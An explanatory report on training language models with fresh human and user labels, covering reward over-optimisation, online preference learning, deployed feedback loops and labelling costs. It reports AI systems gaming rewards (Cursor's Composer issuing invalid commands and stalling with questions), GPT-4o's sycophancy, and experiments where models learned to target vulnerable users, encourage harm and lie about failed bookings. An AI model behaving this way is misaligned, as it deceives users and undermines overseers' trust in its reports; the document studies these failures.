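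If a developer trains a model on near copies of a test, the test no longer shows how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky for that reason, and prefer to keep some tests unlike anything in the training data. Random checks on real sessions avoid the artificiality of invented scenarios, particularly if reviewers choose the sessions after they have ended. But reviewers will rarely see the model face the temptations that invented scenarios provide, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

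## Experiments comparing fresh labels with fixed datasets

Labels can go out of date because users start asking for different things, or because training changes the model until its answers no longer resemble the ones people judged. The main controlled comparisons test only the effect of changes in the model. Researchers keep the prompts fixed and vary whether the judged answers come from the current model or an earlier one. If fresh labels do better in these experiments, that supports only part of the case for training on labelled deployment inputs, because the experiments don't test what happens when users' requests change.

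These experiments also rarely use human labellers, because human labels are expensive. Researchers usually rely on a large reward model instead, which lets them check any answer against the same standard that produced the labels. This would cost far too much with people.

### How training exploits a fixed reward model

When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, its answers improve at first. As training goes on, they become less like the answers the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. If labellers usually preferred the longer of two answers, for instance, the language model may learn to ramble, and its score will keep rising while its answers get worse, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

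In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on held-back ones. An over-optimised model also scores highly on held-back prompts, so testing it with the same reward model does not reveal the problem. Lambert calls this a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem. That is true of the language model, but the reward model has failed to generalise from the answers people judged to new ones.

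Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and optimised a language model against each one. They then scored the language models' answers with the large reward model, treating its score as the true reward.

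Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved. The gain in true reward, R, closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they raised n to 60,000.

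A developer can avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but then misses any better answers further from the language model's starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from that point worked no better than stopping early. Larger reward models reduced the problem, while a larger language model peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they are still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

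### What more labels on old answers can do

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons raised true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many helped substantially. The researchers found no simple formula for the size of the benefit.

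In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula for how the highest true reward they could reach depends on the number of comparisons, M. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. The highest reward closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are constants. The shape of the curve stayed much the same when the labeller was noisy enough to change a third of the labels.

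This growth is so slow that, on the fitted curve, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, and for the smallest reward model a curve in log M fitted almost as well, which would give 150 million instead. On either curve, a developer who has already collected several hundred thousand comparisons would gain little from collecting more of the same sort.

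All the answers in this experiment came from the starting model, and the theory behind the curve assumes that nobody uses knowledge of answer quality to choose which pairs to compare. A developer who labels the improved model's answers breaks that assumption, so the curve describes what a fixed dataset can do. Aouad and colleagues leave other ways of collecting comparisons to future work.

Gao and colleagues did predict what fresh labels would add. Suppose the developer collects new labels and trains a new reward model k times, and the language model moves a distance of d/k in each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

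R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, β · d · log 2, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. If this is right, a developer could get much of the benefit from a few rounds. But the researchers didn't test the prediction, and they expected it to fail when rounds become very short. The prediction also holds only if every new reward model is as good as the first, which would presumably take a fair number of new labels each round.

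Fresh labels also can't correct the labeller's mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. If the same people had judged it again from the same angle, they would have rewarded that behaviour again. Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out this kind of error because it treats the labeller's judgements as the truth.

### Old and new answers with the same labels

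Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of fresh answers in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They compared two versions of one training method, using the same prompts and loss. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset of judged pairs of answers. The online version kept writing new pairs, and a preference model picked the better answer in each. The preference model had learned from the fixed dataset, which was labelled by an 11-billion-parameter model, so the online version had no extra labels from that labeller.

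The online version reached a higher peak on all four datasets, although the researchers tried many settings for the fixed-dataset version and only one for the online version. The difference was larger for summarising and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. The researchers then tested five possible explanations for the difference.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
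| Online training covers a wider range of answers | Train offline on everything the online version wrote, in random order | Little improvement, except on chat |
| The fixed dataset contains poor answers | Replace them with answers from the finished online model | Win rate stayed low |
| Online models are better at telling good answers from bad | Check how each model ranks the pairs in the fixed dataset | Offline models ranked more pairs correctly but wrote worse answers |
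| The loss, which contrasts two answers, works badly offline | Train the model only to imitate the better answer | Gap remained, except on chat |
| The models are too small | Go from 770 million parameters to 3 and 11 billion | Gap narrowed slowly |

These tests don't rule out every explanation. When the model only imitated the better answer, training offline on the online version's answers worked about as well as online training, so a wider range of answers may matter more in that case. It also seemed to matter more for larger models. Training offline on those answers doesn't help a developer much in practice, because the only way to get them is to do the online training first.

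Offline training did improve when at least one answer in each pair came from the model about to be trained. Shuffling the online data slightly didn't reduce performance, but shuffling it a lot did, so the data didn't need to be exactly fresh.

The online version did better without any new labels, so a developer worried about cost can get part of the benefit of freshness with computing power and no human labour. New labels would probably add more, because the preference model became less accurate as the answers moved away from its training data.

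Tang and colleagues cite work by Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear advantage to online training in some cases, such as when the fixed dataset already covers the best answers. A developer with excellent examples of everything users want might do fine without fresh answers, but such examples are least likely to exist for the new kinds of request that deployment-labelled training is meant to handle.

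A larger experiment, also from Google DeepMind, tested collecting new labels in each round and supports the main result. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the preferred answer in each. In the offline version, every answer came from the starting model. In the periodic version, they retrained the model after every 25,600 labels, for about eight rounds in all, and collected the next batch of labels on the new model's answers. The periodic version did much better.

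They also tested an online version that updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. This is a less clean test of fresh labels because they changed other things too. For example, they added a small positive amount to every training signal, which prevented the collapse partway through training that earlier online methods tended to have.

### Choosing what to ask

A developer can reduce the number of labels further by collecting only those that would teach the reward model something. Asghari and colleagues added this to their online version. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair the labeller would choose, and the labeller compares the pair on which their predictions differ most. One of the paper's example prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water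 is positive or negative. The labeller's choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which reading they accept, while a choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" would teach the reward model almost nothing.

This method matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match a billion, but this extrapolates fitted curves 5 times beyond the data for the new method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training. The tenfold reduction in labels was measured, though the same simulated labeller supplied the training labels and judged the final answers. Real labellers disagree with each other and change their minds, so a method that is good at learning one simulator's preferences may achieve a smaller reduction with them.

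The simulator also returns labels instantly. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next can start. If people took a day to label each batch, collection would take ten months. If they took an hour and worked in shifts around the clock, it would take 13 days. Larger batches would be easier to organise, and the experiments with shuffled data suggest that a little staleness does no harm, but nobody has worked out how much of the tenfold saving would remain with larger batches.

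This work builds on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), which used a method called double Thompson sampling. The method picks each answer in a pair with a probability equal to the chance that the answer is the best one, given the reward model's uncertainty. It needed far fewer questions to reach high performance than picking answers while ignoring uncertainty. However, Asghari and colleagues point out that the experiment updated only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

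*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports needing significantly fewer comparisons. Its method updates less often so that labellers can answer many questions in parallel, which would help with the delay. The paper leaves tests with feedback from real people or language models to future work.

These methods choose which answers to compare. A developer with millions of user requests also has to choose which requests to label at all. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, have a group of reward models vote for the best of 20 answers to each prompt, and measure their disagreement by

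−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of votes for an answer and the sum runs over all the answers. If every reward model picks the same answer, the result is 0. If they split evenly between two, it is about 0.69. In each batch, the prompts with the most disagreement go to the labeller. The reward models label the rest themselves, and the language model trains on both sets. The reward models train only on the labeller's judgements, because otherwise they would reinforce their own mistakes.

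AERO generally did better than three other online methods given the same number of labels, in tests with two small models and up to 30,000 labels. Its advantage was smallest over SEA, which also chooses informative answers but doesn't choose prompts. A reward model again provided the labels.

Hubinger's objection to using several networks as a warning system applies to AERO, because AERO doesn't select a prompt for labelling when all the reward models share a mistake. A developer could limit the damage by also sending some randomly chosen prompts to the labeller.

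The table summarises the savings. Apart from the range for earlier methods, every row comes from simulated labellers.

| Method | Labels used | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online training, Tang and colleagues | The same fixed dataset as offline training | Better than offline training | Experiment |
| Choosing pairs, Asghari and colleagues | Under 20,000 | Equal to offline training on 200,000 | Experiment |
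| The same method | 1 million | Equal to offline training on 1 billion | Extrapolation |
| Earlier methods of active choice | Between a half and a fifth as many | Equal quality | Range given by Asghari and colleagues |
| Choosing prompts, Singhal and colleagues | Up to 30,000 | Better than three online methods with as many labels | Experiment |

### A stronger model as the labeller

If a developer already has a more capable model, that model can supply the labels. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and the more capable model (the teacher) scores every token. These are amplified labels produced without a human. As in DAgger, they cover the situations that the student's own choices lead to.

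The score for each token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gives a token a probability of 10 per cent and the teacher gives it 50 per cent, the score is about 1.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 20 per cent and the teacher 1 per cent, the score is about −3 and training makes it less likely. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) credits this version, which scores only the tokens the student wrote, to Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025).

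In on-policy distillation, an answer of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 scores, whereas a human comparison of two answers gives a single choice. According to *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the method learns from fewer examples than reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, and is more robust than copying a fixed set of the teacher's answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that a small change in the student's answers can cause an arbitrarily large change in what this kind of training does, but doesn't conclude that either fresh or fixed answers are always better.

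The labels take little compute because the teacher only has to read the student's answer. But the scores only measure how likely the teacher was to write each token next, and a high-scoring token can still be part of a wrong answer. The teacher may also be poor at judging text it would never have written itself. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's answer goes on, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends checking the teacher's reliability on the student's answers for this reason. The student's answers are themselves a distribution shift for the teacher, so labelling by an AI system still needs to be tested.

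The usual form of the method also needs the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share. A developer can easily meet these conditions with its own models. It could pay for careful human labels once, to train its largest model, and then use that model as the teacher for smaller ones, training them on their own answers. That would spread the cost over a range of products, though the smaller models would probably inherit any faults in the large one.

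### When no stronger teacher exists

The developer of the most capable model has no better model to use as a teacher. One option is to give a copy of the student extra information and use that copy as the teacher. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes this as on-policy self-distillation. For example, the developer might give the copy a worked solution and have it score the attempts of a student without that solution. In principle, the developer could also give the copy z from learning the prior. The copy's only advantage over the student is the information it receives, so a person or an automatic check still has to supply that information.

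*When to Follow the Teacher* also proposes a safeguard for teachers in general. The method weights each of the teacher's suggestions according to how much it would raise the student's expected reward, so the student doesn't imitate advice it can't use. This works when success can be measured, as in mathematics with known answers, but there may be no way to measure the success of a forecast about the next decade or advice on an ethical problem.

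A weaker model could do the labelling instead, but this worked poorly for human preferences in experiments by Burns and colleagues. People would then have to do it, with whatever help AI systems can give them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that a model could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the reasons, and that their methods for choosing questions could work with this kind of feedback. Choosing questions well would be most valuable here, because these labels take the most effort. But the savings measured so far come from experiments in which the labeller was a model much larger than the one it judged.

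## Deployed systems that learn from their own users

Most of the experiments on fresh labels used a model as the labeller and kept the prompts fixed. Several companies have retrained their models repeatedly on people's judgements, and some do it on live customer requests. These deployments are less controlled than the experiments, and the companies choose what to publish, but they involve real people whose requests change.

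### Weekly labels from paid workers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained the reward model and the language model roughly once a week and gave the crowdworkers the latest versions to talk to. This added 22,000 comparisons to Anthropic's existing 96,000 on helpfulness.

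Anthropic's reward models were less reliable on high-scoring answers, which Bai and colleagues blamed on a lack of such answers in the training data. A better language model writes more of them for people to judge. To test the idea, the researchers trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from the starting model. The second used equal shares from the starting model, a version that picked the best of several answers, and the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Only a third of its data came from the weekly updates, though, so the test doesn't show how much they contributed by themselves.

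The labels were also rough. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, and new labels would contain the same mistake.

Meta collected over a million labelled comparisons, in weekly batches, to train its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly if it never sees the latest model's answers, so Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of training. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at rhyming than earlier versions. Meta fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions. In human evaluations, the largest finished model was roughly level with ChatGPT, winning 36 per cent of comparisons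 and tying 31.5 per cent. Meta kept the practice for the next generation, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds with new human preferences in each.

Anthropic and Meta, for Llama 2, paid workers to write prompts and judge the answers. The answers were newly generated, but the prompts were whatever the workers thought to ask, which may differ a lot from what customers want.

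### Live requests with paid judges

Meta later combined paid annotators with customers' conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025. For each round, it selected conversations from live traffic, and the annotators compared possible replies, answered questions about their quality and rewrote bad ones.

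This is the closest published example of training on deployment inputs labelled by humans. It also measures how quickly labels go out of date. Each row in the table below is a reward model trained on all comparisons collected up to that row's month, and each column shows how often the model agreed with annotators on one month's batch.

| Reward model trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
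|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell from 72.5 to 57.2 per cent, not far above guessing, on a batch dated less than four weeks later. Retraining on the new batch restored accuracy each time, with little or no loss on the old ones. The table doesn't show what caused the drop, because users' requests, the model's replies and the product were all changing at once. Some of the drop may also come from quirks of each batch.

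Meta also ran a user test of training on fresh prompts. It trained two copies of one model, one on recent conversations and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent conversations scored 10.6 per cent higher on engagement depth (how much people use the characters if they use them at all) and 1.6 per cent higher on engagement breadth (how regularly people use them). Each prompt included the earlier part of a conversation, with the model's replies, so here too the advantage could come from newer requests or from newer replies.

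Seven of the eight releases increased both measures in week-long trials against the existing model. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. A firm can therefore improve its commercial metrics by labelling its live traffic by hand, but these metrics measure use, and someone can spend more time with a character without benefiting.

The twelfth version was the exception. Engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent, although a reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, did so in only 43.7 per cent. The twelfth version was over-optimised, and one visible symptom was that it used too many emojis. Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models' win rates, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a warning sign.

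Live traffic also exposed faults that Meta could fix with labels. The model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. After Meta built training examples from these failures and collected extra comparisons for the reward model, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

### Learning from programmers' keystrokes

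Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains on what its users do, without paid judges. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

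0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further edits elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can compute the next one. In September 2025 this took between one and a half and two hours. At more than 400 million requests a day, users make at least 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Since a bad suggestion wastes only a moment, this is close to the low-stakes setting that Christiano described. Jain contrasts this approach with that of most other developers, who use fixed datasets or paid labellers and release a new model every few months.

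The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. The improvement seems to have come mainly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

Acceptance rate can be a misleading target. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to also count how many accepted characters programmers kept. A later model raised that number by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent.

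Rejections are ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same kind of training, which records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Collecting labels this way takes almost no effort, but it also records a rejection when the programmer has looked away to answer the phone.

### Composer and its loopholes

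In March 2026, Cursor reported doing the same for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Most of Composer's training uses simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not. Training on live sessions removes the mismatch between simulated and real users. Each round collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to catch regressions. A round takes about five hours.

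In trials with users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Such gains could add up if a firm can repeat them several times a week, but the researchers don't show how long the improvement continues.

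Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward.

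Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. That is probably true of broken commands, but it is less convincing for faults that users can't see. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security flaw that nobody has noticed by then would count as a success. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Feedback would then arrive later, and each mistake could do more damage before anyone reacted.

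### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on users' reactions happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

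OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

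OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company published no experiment that separated their effects. The ratings probably contributed, but the evidence does not show that they were the only cause.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

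The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of reaction that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. Because the flattery was widespread, reviewers told to look for it in a random sample of the conversations would have had a better chance of catching it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It kept using ratings, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

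### Learning whom to manipulate

A model trained on users' ratings might also learn to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users and then trained on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in total.

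| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking travel when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
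| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model did this even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

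Standard tests missed the problem. Training with 2 per cent of such users did not change the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data improved those scores but did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. A developer who relied on the benchmarks could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognise.

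Training also made larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave worse. But no real people took part. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be easy to exploit, and they concede that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but nobody knows how many real users do.

Checking real conversations at random would be more likely than a benchmark to find such a fault. If 2 per cent of conversations go wrong, 150 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if only one conversation in 50 resembles therapy, and 2 per cent of those go wrong, the same chance would require about 7,500 checks. The developer could reduce that number by sampling more heavily from conversations in which people ask for personal advice.

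### Quick reactions and careful judgements

Developers get user reactions free, within seconds or hours, and in greater numbers than any team of labellers could produce. Careful judgements of the same conversations take longer, and reviewers have to be paid to make them. However, reviewers can notice things that users can't. In the booking setting, the user never saw that the tool had failed, but a reviewer with the full record could see that the model had lied.

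Training on users' ratings also gives the model more to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But the conversation, or memory of earlier ones, may give it a lot of information about a user, which it can use to adapt its behaviour to that person's weaknesses.

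Meta had both users' reactions and more careful labels from annotators, and it used the annotators' preferences as the main reward. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after a lot of filtering. They tried five signals, including love-heart reactions and written complaints, and used two to select training examples: a thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes.

Careful labels may matter most for testing. In another of Meta's experiments, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training on one randomly chosen annotator's labels worked about as well as training only on pairs where all three agreed. When the researchers tested the reward models against single labels, training appeared to raise accuracy only from about 59 per cent to 61.5 at best. On pairs where all three agreed, the same training raised accuracy from about 67 per cent to between 71 and 73.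 Noise in the single labels had hidden much of the improvement. A developer could therefore train on cheaper single-annotator labels and save the careful ones for deciding whether to release the model, although Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter labels in training too.

Users also write replies, which contain more information than a rating but are harder to turn into training data. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. Someone who asks for a shorter answer may be in a hurry today and want a long one tomorrow. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes extracting lessons from the text a model encounters in use, such as error messages, and training on those lessons without ratings or human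 labels. This would save labelling work, but the developer would have to trust the model to draw the right lessons, and would still need some independent check that it had.

### Whose conversations a developer can use

Both kinds of label require data from customers, which developers can't always use. Meta didn't train Llama 2 on its users' data. For its AI characters, Meta does use users' conversations with them, but annotators see only those that pass automatic checks for identifying information and a separate safety filter.

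These filters protect users but also change what the labels cover. If the filters remove a conversation because it contains someone's medical details or a dangerous request, annotators never judge how the model handled it. Meta also removes near-duplicates and limits each character to 3 per cent of the sample. The sample is therefore no longer a random sample of D\*, so an error rate measured on it can't be applied directly to all traffic. The missing conversations may well include many where good conduct matters most.

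Training on keystrokes also uses the code around each suggestion, which may belong to the programmer's employer, although a keystroke seems less intrusive because nobody has to read anything to produce the label. Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer don't discuss privacy or consent. In other cases the developer never receives the data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* notes that the servers where training happens typically can't access the environments where customers run the model, so its method needs only a record of each session. If a customer won't share that record, they get a model trained on other people's work.

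## What labels cost and how long they take

A developer with permission to train on a customer's conversation still has to pay someone to label it, then wait for the label. Pretraining text doesn't need labels, and developers get most of it free.

### Text that nobody pays for

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes a writer types 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median legal minimum wage across 167 countries. At that speed and wage, a word costs about a fifth of a cent, and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion.

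They compared this with the cost of training each model, counting hardware, energy and, for a few models, staff. The text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training in every case. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, although the paper's abstract gives a range of only 10 to 1,000. Eight of the ten companies they examined would have owed more than a tenth of their annual revenue for one dataset, and three would have owed more than all of it.

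Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method prices the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. But a developer that had to pay for text would surely buy less of it and use it more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that training on the same text four times loses little quality. So the estimate is better as a measure of how much labour developers get free than as a forecast of what they would spend.

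Developers pay some publishers and websites for licences, but they collect most of their text from the web for almost nothing. In pretraining, each word of that text serves as a label. Even at Kandpal and Raffel's rates, a dollar would buy about 470 of these labels, while it buys roughly one human judgement of which answer is better. Generalisation from pretraining is so cheap for the developer because other people have already written the text, usually for their own reasons.

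Making developers pay for web text would do little to make the labelled method more competitive, because both methods normally start from a pretrained model and so both would cost more. The developer would still have to decide whether to buy further labels.

### What people charge

According to Lambert, a single human preference costs about $1 or more in 2026, and the price can exceed $10 per prompt. At those prices, the million or so comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

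Experts cost much more. The best public figures come from Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's advertised pay and its summary of pay across the industry in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn by training AI").

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks, across the industry | $12–25 |
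| Average AI trainer, across the industry | $31 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 |
| Finance specialists at Mercor | $60–180 |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 |
| Average at Mercor | $111 |

Labellers can earn less than advertised. Dagens PS also cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that one company promised Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

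The developer also pays the recruiter's share. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, summarises a Mercor financial document that the news site The Information obtained. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, so an expert who earns $111 an hour costs the developer about $167. At that price, the 12,500 hours in the invented ledger for learning the prior would cost about $2.1 million.

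The number of labels a worker can produce in an hour depends on the task. Ifeng's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026) describes a worker it calls Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria for judging answers. Each task took a few hours, and someone else then reviewed it. At $167 an hour, three hours of work costs about $500 before the review. But a good list of criteria can help a person or an AI system mark many answers to the same question, so the developer may get far more than one label for the money.

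In China, AI companies also buy records of what people do with software. Guixingren Pro's *AI Data Companies Are Fierce* (2026) cites several people in the industry who say one record of a user's behaviour sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440). A complete record of a work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). A company with many users already has records like these, and can train on them if its users allow it.

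High prices have also made buyers more careful. According to Guixingren Pro, developers have started calculating the return on the datasets they buy and training models with and without a dataset to see whether the data helps. They blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

### What developers spend in total

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of it, roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. By June, Mercor was earning revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year. Some of this revenue came from evaluation work rather than training data.

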